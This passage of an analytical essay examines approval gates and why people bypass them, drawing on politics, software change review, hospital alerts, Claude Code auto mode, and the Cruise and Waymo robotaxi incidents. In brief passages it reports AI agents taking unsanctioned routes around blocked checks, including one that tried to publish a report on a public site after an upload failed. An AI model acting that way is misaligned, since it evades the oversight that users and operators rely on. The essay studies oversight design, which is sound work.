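(1 − *P*)*r* > *P l*.

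Suppose a reviewer rescues a share *r* of the tasks an agent would fail alone, but causes it to fail a share *l* of the tasks it would complete alone. If the agent completes 90% of its tasks alone, *r* has to be more than nine times *l* for the reviewer to raise the completion rate. If it completes 35% alone, *r* only has to be a little over half of *l*. The same reviewer could therefore raise a weak agent's completion rate and lower a strong one's.

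*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In one design, a coordinator assigned work to other agents and checked their results. Compared with a single agent, this design raised average success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, but cut it from 56.8% to 28.2% in a planning game based on Minecraft. On the other four benchmarks, the coordinated team did about as well as the single agent at best and 19% worse at worst.

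Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. The coordinator also divided up the work, so its checks may not explain the gain on financial analysis, where agents could study company filings and news in parallel. In the planning game, by contrast, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the supplies before a third made the item, although the third could have done everything in a few steps. Kim and colleagues estimate that the coordinated teams used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so current models may pass the 45% mark on more of these tasks.

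In the gate experiment by Sankar and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter model completed 72.7% of its tasks when the gate gave a reason for each block, up from 68.3% without the gate. That is about 12 more tasks out of 278, which could be due to chance. In one successful correction, the smallest model asked a customer to pay a phone bill that was not yet due, was told why the gate had blocked the request, and then requested payment of the overdue bill instead.

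Useful feedback seems to matter more than the number of revisions. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 60 code changes written by AI agents and found that the successful ones had often received concrete comments and targeted revisions. Extra commits or tests did not help unless they addressed the reviewer's objection. Reviewers may give better feedback on changes that already look promising, so the comments may not have caused the success. But if a pipeline returns only "blocked", the agent has to guess what to change.

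## Work that goes around the review

When a check keeps delaying or blocking people's work, some of them will look for a way around it. Their route may be legal, as it was for the French majority that turned its ordinances into laws, or it may break the rules. Either way, the work never reaches the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer could not stop it.

### When a bypass pays

Suppose an employee wants to make an acceptable change. If she submits it, she waits for a time *D*, and with probability *f* the gate wrongly blocks it, which costs her *B*. If she bypasses the gate, she spends some effort *E*, and with probability *q* someone finds out and imposes a penalty *F*. She gains from bypassing if

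*D* + *f B* > *E* + *q F*.

Suppose a review takes an employee 10 minutes and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable changes, and each wrongful block takes up two hours of her time. Submitting an acceptable change then takes her 16 minutes on average. If bypassing the review takes 2 minutes and carries a 1% chance of being caught, with a penalty as bad as losing ten hours, her expected loss is equivalent to only 8 minutes. The company could deter her by raising the chance of being caught above 2.3%. If it added a second, identical review, submitting would take about 31 minutes on average, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 4.9%.

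Few people would calculate whether review is worthwhile, and it burdens some more than others, so an extra check leads some people to bypass review while others keep submitting their work. Delay can matter as much as rejection. When a reviewer has little spare time, a modest increase in submissions can make the queue much longer, which could cause a large increase in bypassing.

### How many harmful actions the gate still catches

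If a gate catches a share *c* of the harmful actions it receives, and a share *u* of all work bypasses it, it catches *c*(1 − *u*) of all harmful actions. A gate that catches 90% of the harmful actions it receives catches 72% overall if 20% of work bypasses it. Two independent gates of this quality would catch 99% of the harmful actions they received, but only 59% overall if the extra delay led people to route 40% of work around them. The second gate reduces protection once more than 27% of work bypasses the gates.

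Adding a second gate can also increase false alarms. If each gate blocks 5% of acceptable actions, then in a set of 1,000 actions of which 20 are harmful, one gate stops 14.4 harmful actions and blocks 39 acceptable ones. Two gates stop 11.9 harmful actions and block 57 acceptable ones.

These figures assume that harmful work bypasses the gate as often as other work does. The result changes a great deal if it does not:

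| How often harmful work bypasses, compared with all work | One gate, 20% of work bypasses | Two gates, 40% of work bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as often | 86% caught | 89% caught |
| Half as often | 81% | 79% |
| Equally often | 72% | 59% |
| One and a half times as often | 63% | 40% |

The second gate helps only if harmful work bypasses review less than about 42% as often as work in general. That could happen if people skip the review only for routine commands. But someone who knows her action is forbidden is likely to bypass review more often than usual. With a 90% chance of a block, submitting the action to the single gate would take the employee in the example 118 minutes instead of 16, so she has far more reason to avoid it. Someone about to do harm by mistake doesn't know it, and will probably bypass the gate about as often as her colleagues. Anthropic's internal log includes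 incidents in which AI agents, too, took unsanctioned routes when a check blocked them.

### Ordinances and executive orders

In March 1986, Jacques Chirac formed a conservative government under a Socialist president, François Mitterrand. Parliament authorised the government to carry out parts of its programme by ordinance, but Mitterrand refused to sign three of the ordinances that year. One would have begun the sale of 65 nationalised businesses (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1986). The others concerned electoral boundaries and working time (*Revue Politique et Parlementaire*).

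The first refusal delayed the sales by only a few weeks. Mitterrand formally refused on 16 July, and Chirac announced a bill with the same content on television that day (Gaxie, *Jeux croisés*). The bill became law on 6 August. The government declared it urgent and used Article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes the National Assembly without a vote unless the deputies bring down the government. The Senate then declined to debate it (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif aux modalités d'application des privatisations*, 1986). The bill therefore received little more scrutiny than the ordinance would have.

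Mitterrand may not have wanted to stop the sales. Gaxie writes that the president himself suggested the legislative route and made it easier, and interprets his refusal as a symbolic act meant to win political advantage. *Mitterrand and his Govt on collision road* (The Press, 1986) reports that several commentators linked the refusal to the presidential election due in two years, because it would help him keep left-wing voters. A reviewer may be content to be bypassed, because it can object in public without taking responsibility for the outcome.

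American presidents can sometimes act alone when Congress does not pass a law. In December 2010, a bill to give legal status to many immigrants who had arrived as children won 55 votes in the Senate, five short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. In June 2012, the Obama administration used a departmental memorandum to protect many of the same people from deportation. This policy was weaker than the bill because it gave them renewable two-year permits but no path to citizenship. It was also less secure than a law would have been, and the next administration tried to end it.

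William Howell argues in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that the obstacles to passing a law also protect a president who acts without one. Krehbiel's model shows how. In the earlier example, with senators at positions 1 to 100 and the president at 10, the filibuster kept a policy at 55 in place. If the president can legally change the policy by executive order, he can move it 21 points, to 34, because the 66 senators who would like to move it back to the right are one vote short of the 67 they need to override his veto. If he set it at 30, 70 senators would want to move it back, and they could override him.

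Presidents do not consistently issue more orders when the other party controls Congress, as we would expect if gridlock alone drove them to act. Howell counted significant executive orders after 1945 and found more when the majorities in Congress were small or internally divided, but fewer under divided government. Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower, in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), studied orders from 1905 to 2013. They found that presidents issued more orders under divided government before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few staff and little ability to oversee the executive, and fewer after that. In the bypass model, a hostile Congress gives the president more reason to go around it, but one with enough resources also raises the expected penalty for doing so. Counts of orders leave out other routes, such as the memorandum of 2012, so they may understate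 how often presidents acted alone.

### Change approval in software companies

Many companies require a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve changes to important software. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), by DORA, a research programme at Google, tested whether this helps. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked in or near software development, recruiting them through email lists and social media and asking them to pass the survey on. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with statements about their organisation. DORA's *Survey Questions* includes the statement that a senior manager must approve all significant changes before they take effect.

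DORA sorted respondents into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how quickly service recovered. The lowest group, 12% of respondents, released software at most once a month, and about half of its changes caused problems. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in this group. If half of all respondents worked under such a requirement, about 17% of that half would be in the lowest group, compared with 7% of the other half, so most respondents with outside approval would still be in a higher group.

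DORA's survey found no evidence linking formal approval to fewer failed changes. Its account of earlier research is confusing. One sentence reports a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which would mean fewer failures, but another cites the same 2014 report as finding no such benefit. DORA did find support for the idea that when more approvals slowed the process, teams released larger batches of changes less often, and more releases failed.

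Batching lets a team go through review once instead of many times, though the board still receives every change. It also makes each release more likely to fail. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a problem, a release that contains 20 of them has a 33% chance of containing at least one faulty change. The total number of faulty changes stays the same, but it takes longer to find the one responsible for a problem, and the board has more to read at once.

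The survey cannot show that approval caused the poor performance. Respondents answered only once, and DORA notes that companies often add approvals after their software fails. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse, which DORA attributes to both heavy processes and tightly connected systems. Part of the association follows from the definitions, because any wait for approval lengthens the time a change takes to reach users, which is one of the performance measures. The results support the claim that these gates are slow and offer no obvious protection, but they don't show how often people bypass them, since the questions on outside approval cover only what the rules require.

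According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reached a similar view, finding the boards largely ineffective as a control. The regulator's report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), says that the boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate could also mean that teams prepared their changes well because they knew a board would see them.

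### Medication alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations. These alerts are weaker than approval gates because doctors can usually dismiss them. How often doctors do so shows how people respond to a check that interrupts them many times a day.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed existing studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Karen Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts on outpatient prescriptions. Doctors overrode 53% of them. In a sample of these overrides, the researchers judged about half to be appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 92%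 for allergy alerts and 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function.

A doctor who learns that most allergy alerts are false alarms saves time by dismissing them, and may then start dismissing kidney alerts too. If so, the false alarms from one check cause more real problems to get past another. The override rate alone cannot show whether this has happened, because it counts correct and careless dismissals together.

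### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code's permission prompts create a similar problem. In August 2026, Anthropic published data on how people respond to these prompts, to justify making auto mode the default on several of its subscription tiers. Users approved 97% of prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but this does not show that they check plans more carefully for danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else.

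Many users also avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns them off. By June, 62% of users had used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About half the users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some of these commands in advance, and many rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

In the company's experiment with dangerous commands, the 1,053 paid testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. The published counts allow a comparison of the testers' decisions with those of the auto mode classifier on the same commands:

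| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the 89% the classifier blocked alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they refused only 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. An inattentive person may therefore add less to an AI reviewer than the calculation assuming independent errors suggested.

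The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This fits the idea that repeated prompts wear down attention, but testers who had seen many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random.

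If real users were as careless as the testers, and a quarter of dangerous actions occurred in sessions without prompts, manual review would catch about 10% of them. Ending the bypass would raise that only to the testers' 13.6%, because careless approval lets through far more dangerous actions than the bypass does. With the same amount of bypassing, a classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous actions it reviewed would catch 67% overall. The bypass would then let through more dangerous actions than the classifier missed, so reducing it becomes more valuable as the reviewer improves.

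These calculations may be unfair to real users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. However, knowing that they were being evaluated might have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic's other evidence is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions flagged by the company's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

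### Making review cheaper than the bypass

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that adding approvals in response to failures, as a company might after discovering a bypass, can create a vicious cycle, because slower approval leads to larger batches and more failures. It recommends approval by a colleague on the same team, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for changes that an analysis flags as high-risk. It also advises making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies, because people can use a separate emergency route whenever they are in a hurry.

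Grading review by risk lets a company use strict gates without delaying everyone. Suppose the riskiest tenth of actions contains 80% of the harmful ones, and only that tenth goes through two gates. Together the gates catch 99% of the harmful actions they review. If people bypass them with 5% of the riskiest actions, the company catches 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.95, or 75%, of all harmful actions. A single gate for every action caught 72% when people bypassed it with 20% of their work. For a thousand actions, the graded system needs fewer than 200 reviews and the single gate needs 800. This advantage depends on how accurately the company sorts actions by risk. If the riskiest tenth contained only 60% of the harmful actions, the graded system would catch 56%. Claude Code's exemption for file edits in the user's project carries the risk that harmful edits skip review.

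Hospital data support grading alerts by severity, though not conclusively. In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that graded them and with 10% at the one that did not. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. But the first hospital's system did not let doctors override the most severe alerts, so the 100% figure does not show that they paid more attention. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

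Showing fewer prompts can help when most are unnecessary. In *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (2006), Nidhi Shah and colleagues describe a system that interrupted doctors for only 29% of its alerts and displayed the rest without requiring a response. Doctors accepted 67% of the alerts that interrupted them, a higher rate than most in van der Sijs's review, but the study had no comparison group. Anthropic's results suggest that fewer prompts would not be enough for coding agents, because testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in a session, when they were most alert.

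Automated checks reduce both the delay and the reviewer's fatigue. If the gate in the first example took a few seconds and wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable changes, the employee would lose about half a minute on average by submitting a change, much less than the 8 minutes she loses by bypassing the gate. Auto mode also brings some exempted work back under review, because it ignores users' broad approval rules while it is on. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were driving its engineers to turn off the checks, but gives no figures on how many stopped doing so. An automated gate needs a low false-alarm rate on the work it actually receives. On the ambiguous requests in Ji and colleagues' test, the reviewer blocked 32% of the acceptable actions it examined. At that rate, the employee would lose about 38 minutes on average per submission and would again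 have a reason to bypass the gate.

A company can also block the route around the review. In Pan and Hou's system, only the ToolGateway can write to the database, so an agent with no other access cannot skip the review. Blocking that route also makes the gate's false alarms harder to get around. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly unavoidable alert that warned doctors not to prescribe a certain antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed.

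Before closing a route around the review, a company can find out what people use it for. It can compare the actions taken with those a reviewer approved to find the share that bypassed review, then inspect a sample of those for harm. If the sample is mostly safe, routine commands, the company can officially exempt them. If harmful actions are common, the company has to close the route, but it should first reduce the review's delays and false alarms so that people have less reason to find another.

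## When blocking an action is not safe

Blocking an order can be dangerous, as Strom's trial showed. Every veto rests on the assumption that the world stays acceptable if nobody approves anything. Tsebelis takes no position on whether that is true of a particular status quo. For an approval gate, the assumption's truth depends on whether the system has a safe state, one it can stay in without causing harm while nobody acts.

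| | Is there a safe state? | Can the system reach it? | When does waiting become costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent email | Yes, the draft | It is already there | Usually after hours or days |
| Half-finished database migration | Yes, the old database or the new one | Only by taking further steps | Within minutes if customers need the data |
| Vehicle in traffic | Usually, parked away from traffic | Only by driving there | Within seconds |
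| Defence against an attack in progress | Not while the attacker has access | Only by acting against the attacker | At once, and the damage grows |

A draft email can usually wait, unless it warns customers about something like a faulty product.

Blocking one step of a task can be unsafe when earlier steps have already been taken. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders to a new database. It closes the shop so that no orders arrive during the move, copies the old orders, connects the shop's software to the new database and reopens. If a reviewer blocks the closing, customers can keep shopping, but if it blocks the connection, the shop stays closed. The old database still works, but going back to it takes more actions, which the same reviewer may also block.

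Blocking an action is safe only if it is safe to leave things as they are. During an attack, the harm continues until someone acts. If an intruder is copying 1,000 customer records a minute and a security agent proposes to disconnect the server, a ten-minute review gives the intruder time to copy another 10,000. But approving every such proposal would also be dangerous, because an intruder could fake the signs of an attack to get the company to shut down its own shop. These proposals therefore still need a review, but it has to be fast.

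### Failing safe and continuing to operate

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a safe state, which usually means stopping. Railway signals that turn red when they lose power are fail-safe, because a stopped train is normally safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its controls have to keep working after a fault.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) calls a system fail-operational if it can maintain a safe state after a fault and still perform at least as well as normal. If it maintains a safe state but performs worse than normal, it is fail-degraded, like a car engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed.

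Approval gates can follow the same three designs. A gate that blocks everything when its reviewer stops responding is fail-safe only if the pipeline is in a safe state at the time. A fail-operational gate needs a second reviewer that can take over without loss of quality. A fail-degraded gate could let the agent continue with a short list of preapproved actions.

Makers of automated vehicles aim for a "minimal risk condition" when a car cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this is only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

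Where a self-driving car should stop after a fault depends on what it can still do. The robotaxi company Cruise ranked faults in five levels, from least to most serious. At the first level, a car could finish its shift, and at the second it could complete its trip and return to the depot. At the third it would pull over, and at the fourth it would slow to a stop clear of junctions and other high-risk areas. At the fifth, when its main driving system had failed completely, it would stop in its lane.

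### The car that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over, then stopped for about a twentieth of a second. It began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the collision, and Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's findings with a California regulator. Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over partly by where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the laser sensors used to locate the impact detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded the frontal impact as a side impact, which called for pulling over.

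The car was already in the outermost lane, where that manoeuvre should have ended, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause. The car stopped because the trapped pedestrian made its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

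In this case, doing nothing was safe, and the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk caused further injury. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise and Koopman propose different remedies. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise states that its updated software would have kept the car still in this collision. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for a remote operator after any detected collision. Cruise's operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. A rule requiring the wait would have protected the pedestrian even though the software had misjudged the collision, so this rule guards against errors nobody has found yet.

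A stopped car also causes problems by blocking traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged the company to make them move out of the way on their own. He offers no direct evidence for this, but a company that receives complaints only about blocked roads does have a reason to prefer that its cars move.

### The cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes what followed. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind,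 and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transport authority (SFCTA), gives a fuller account of the harm. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

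A review system that copes with ordinary demand can fail when one event causes many requests. Suppose remote workers can answer 600 requests an hour from cars and normally receive 300. If an outage raises this to 1,200 an hour, 600 cars will be waiting after an hour, and a car that sends a request then will wait another hour. A company that plans for the average number of requests will be short of reviewers when delay does the most harm.

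Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Even if a place is safe for one car to stop, it may not be safe when many cars stop there at once.

Waymo says it added the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has not published how often a remote worker's answer changed what a car did, so outsiders cannot tell how many mistakes the checks prevented. At a city hearing, the company also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

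A general rule to wait when in doubt would have helped the pedestrian in the Cruise case, where the car moved before its remote operators could stop it. The same rule would have worsened the delays during the power cut, when Waymo's cars were already waiting for workers who could not keep up.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

AI researchers have faced a similar problem in trying to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. One method subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings. At each step, the agent receives

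*r* − *βd*,

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world is from some baseline and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In a simulated restaurant, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it.

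The inaction baseline is the world if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in another test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke, and then put the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so letting it break brought the world closer to the baseline.

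The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. It penalises each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its own work. An approval gate that judges one action at a time makes much the same comparison.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing can itself cause harm. A cleaning robot can safely stop, but an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. The original inaction baseline has the same flaw if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

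How badly this distorts the penalty depends on how researchers measure *d*. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making future states harder to reach than they would be in the baseline. If the baseline is a crash, an agent that lets the car crash matches it and receives no penalty. Another measure, attainable utility, penalises gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve, so it would penalise the agent for preventing the crash. The reward for driving well might outweigh that penalty, but it would still discourage the safer action.

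Stepwise comparison can also discourage cleaning up. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. An approval gate could do worse if it approved opening the door and then blocked closing it.

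Lindner and colleagues add that where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, almost anything an agent does will take the world far from the baseline. A heavy penalty for deviating then stops the agent from acting at all, and a light one allows harmful side effects. They suggest that experts could design a default policy known to be safe and use that as the baseline, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. Experts had designed Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre as a default, but it was safe only if the software knew where the pedestrian was.

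### When approval becomes the safer choice

The calculations in earlier sections counted only one cost of blocking, the loss of acceptable work. If waiting also does damage, a reviewer should block an action only if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *D*.

Here *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *H* is the loss from a miss, and *C* is the loss from a false alarm, as before. *D* is the damage that occurs during the wait, whether or not the action was acceptable. For the unsent email, *D* is usually zero.

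Suppose the reviewer of the shop's migration sees a 5% chance that the new database will corrupt the orders, which would cost $100,000 to repair. An engineer could check the plan and prevent the damage, but that would take an hour. If the plan is sound, the delay wastes $500 of staff time. The shop also loses $200 for every minute it is closed.

| Expected cost | Before the shop closes | After the shop closes |
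|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Block for an hour | $475 | $12,475 |

The reviewer should block the migration before it starts but approve the same plan once the shop has closed, because by then waiting costs an extra $12,000. Its estimate of the risk is the same in both cases. If the engineer could answer within 22 minutes, blocking would be cheaper even with the shop closed.

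A reviewer with omission bias might block in both situations because it underweights the harm from waiting. A reviewer without that bias could still get the second decision wrong if it had not been told that the shop was closed. Auto mode's reviewing model is not shown the results of commands, so it might be shown that the agent tried to close the shop but not whether it succeeded. A designer can tell the reviewer what state the system is in and what will happen if it blocks the action.

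The example also shows why a reviewer should examine the whole plan before the shop closes, when an hour's delay does little harm. A reviewer that examines each command separately may not find the problem until a delay would do much more harm.

### What can happen after a block

Besides approving or waiting, another choice may be to reconnect the shop to the old database. If the agent could do this in ten minutes, it would cost $2,000 in lost sales plus the $475 for the engineer's check, about half the expected cost of approving. Going back would still be slightly cheaper even if repeating the move later closed the shop for another ten minutes.

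| Response to a block or timeout | Where it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Recent steps that the agent can reverse | Other people may already rely on the change |
| Safer alternative | Tasks with more than one route | Each new attempt takes time |
| Escalation to a person | Unusual cases, with someone available | Requests may pile up |
| Automatic approval | Low-risk actions that cannot wait | Harmful actions go through without review |
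| Termination | Systems already in a safe state | Work may be left half finished |

Rolling back a change gets harder with time. Once the shop reopens and customers place orders in the new database, rolling back would lose those orders unless someone copied them across. *Low impact agency* (2023) warns that reversing changes made long ago may cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them.

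When auto mode tells an agent to look for a safer alternative, it also tells the agent not to work around the block. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The refusal did very little harm because the report was in no danger while the agent waited.

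Auto mode has limits of 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, which Anthropic describes as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user would not want. False alarms also count towards these limits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only acceptable work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. At the 31.9% rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests, it would reach 3 consecutive blocks after about 44 actions on average, if the errors were independent.

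Both limits count refusals regardless of the state of the system. If the third refusal came while the shop was closed and nobody was available to take over, auto mode would end the process and leave the shop closed. A designer can avoid this by having the system run an approved rollback before ending the process.

Automatic approval after a deadline prevents a silent reviewer from stopping the work. The United States Constitution uses both automatic approval and automatic rejection for bills sent to the president. If the president neither signs a bill nor returns it to Congress within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and cannot receive it back, in which case it fails.

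A deadline can also combine the costs of waiting and acting. If the migration gate approved automatically after 20 minutes without an answer, the shop would lose $4,000 in sales and still face the $5,000 expected loss from a bad migration. Approving at once would have avoided the lost sales. Automatic approval also gives a proposer a reason to flood the reviewer with requests and wait for the deadline to pass.

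Deadlines may affect reviewers even when silence does not count as approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has had targets for how quickly it decides on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The estimate is imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its plausible range runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

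The drugs approved just before a deadline may have been harder to judge, so the comparison does not prove that haste caused the difference. A company with review deadlines can check its own records to see whether approvals given shortly before a deadline go wrong more often than others.

When an emergency leaves no time for review, the reviewer can examine the response beforehand. A security team could approve in advance a 15-minute disconnection of any server that is sending out customer records, after which a person would decide whether to keep it disconnected. The shop's reviewer could approve the whole migration, including the steps for reversing it, while the shop is still open. Any command outside the approved plan would still need a review, so the plan should state how long the agent may wait for an answer and what it should do if none comes.
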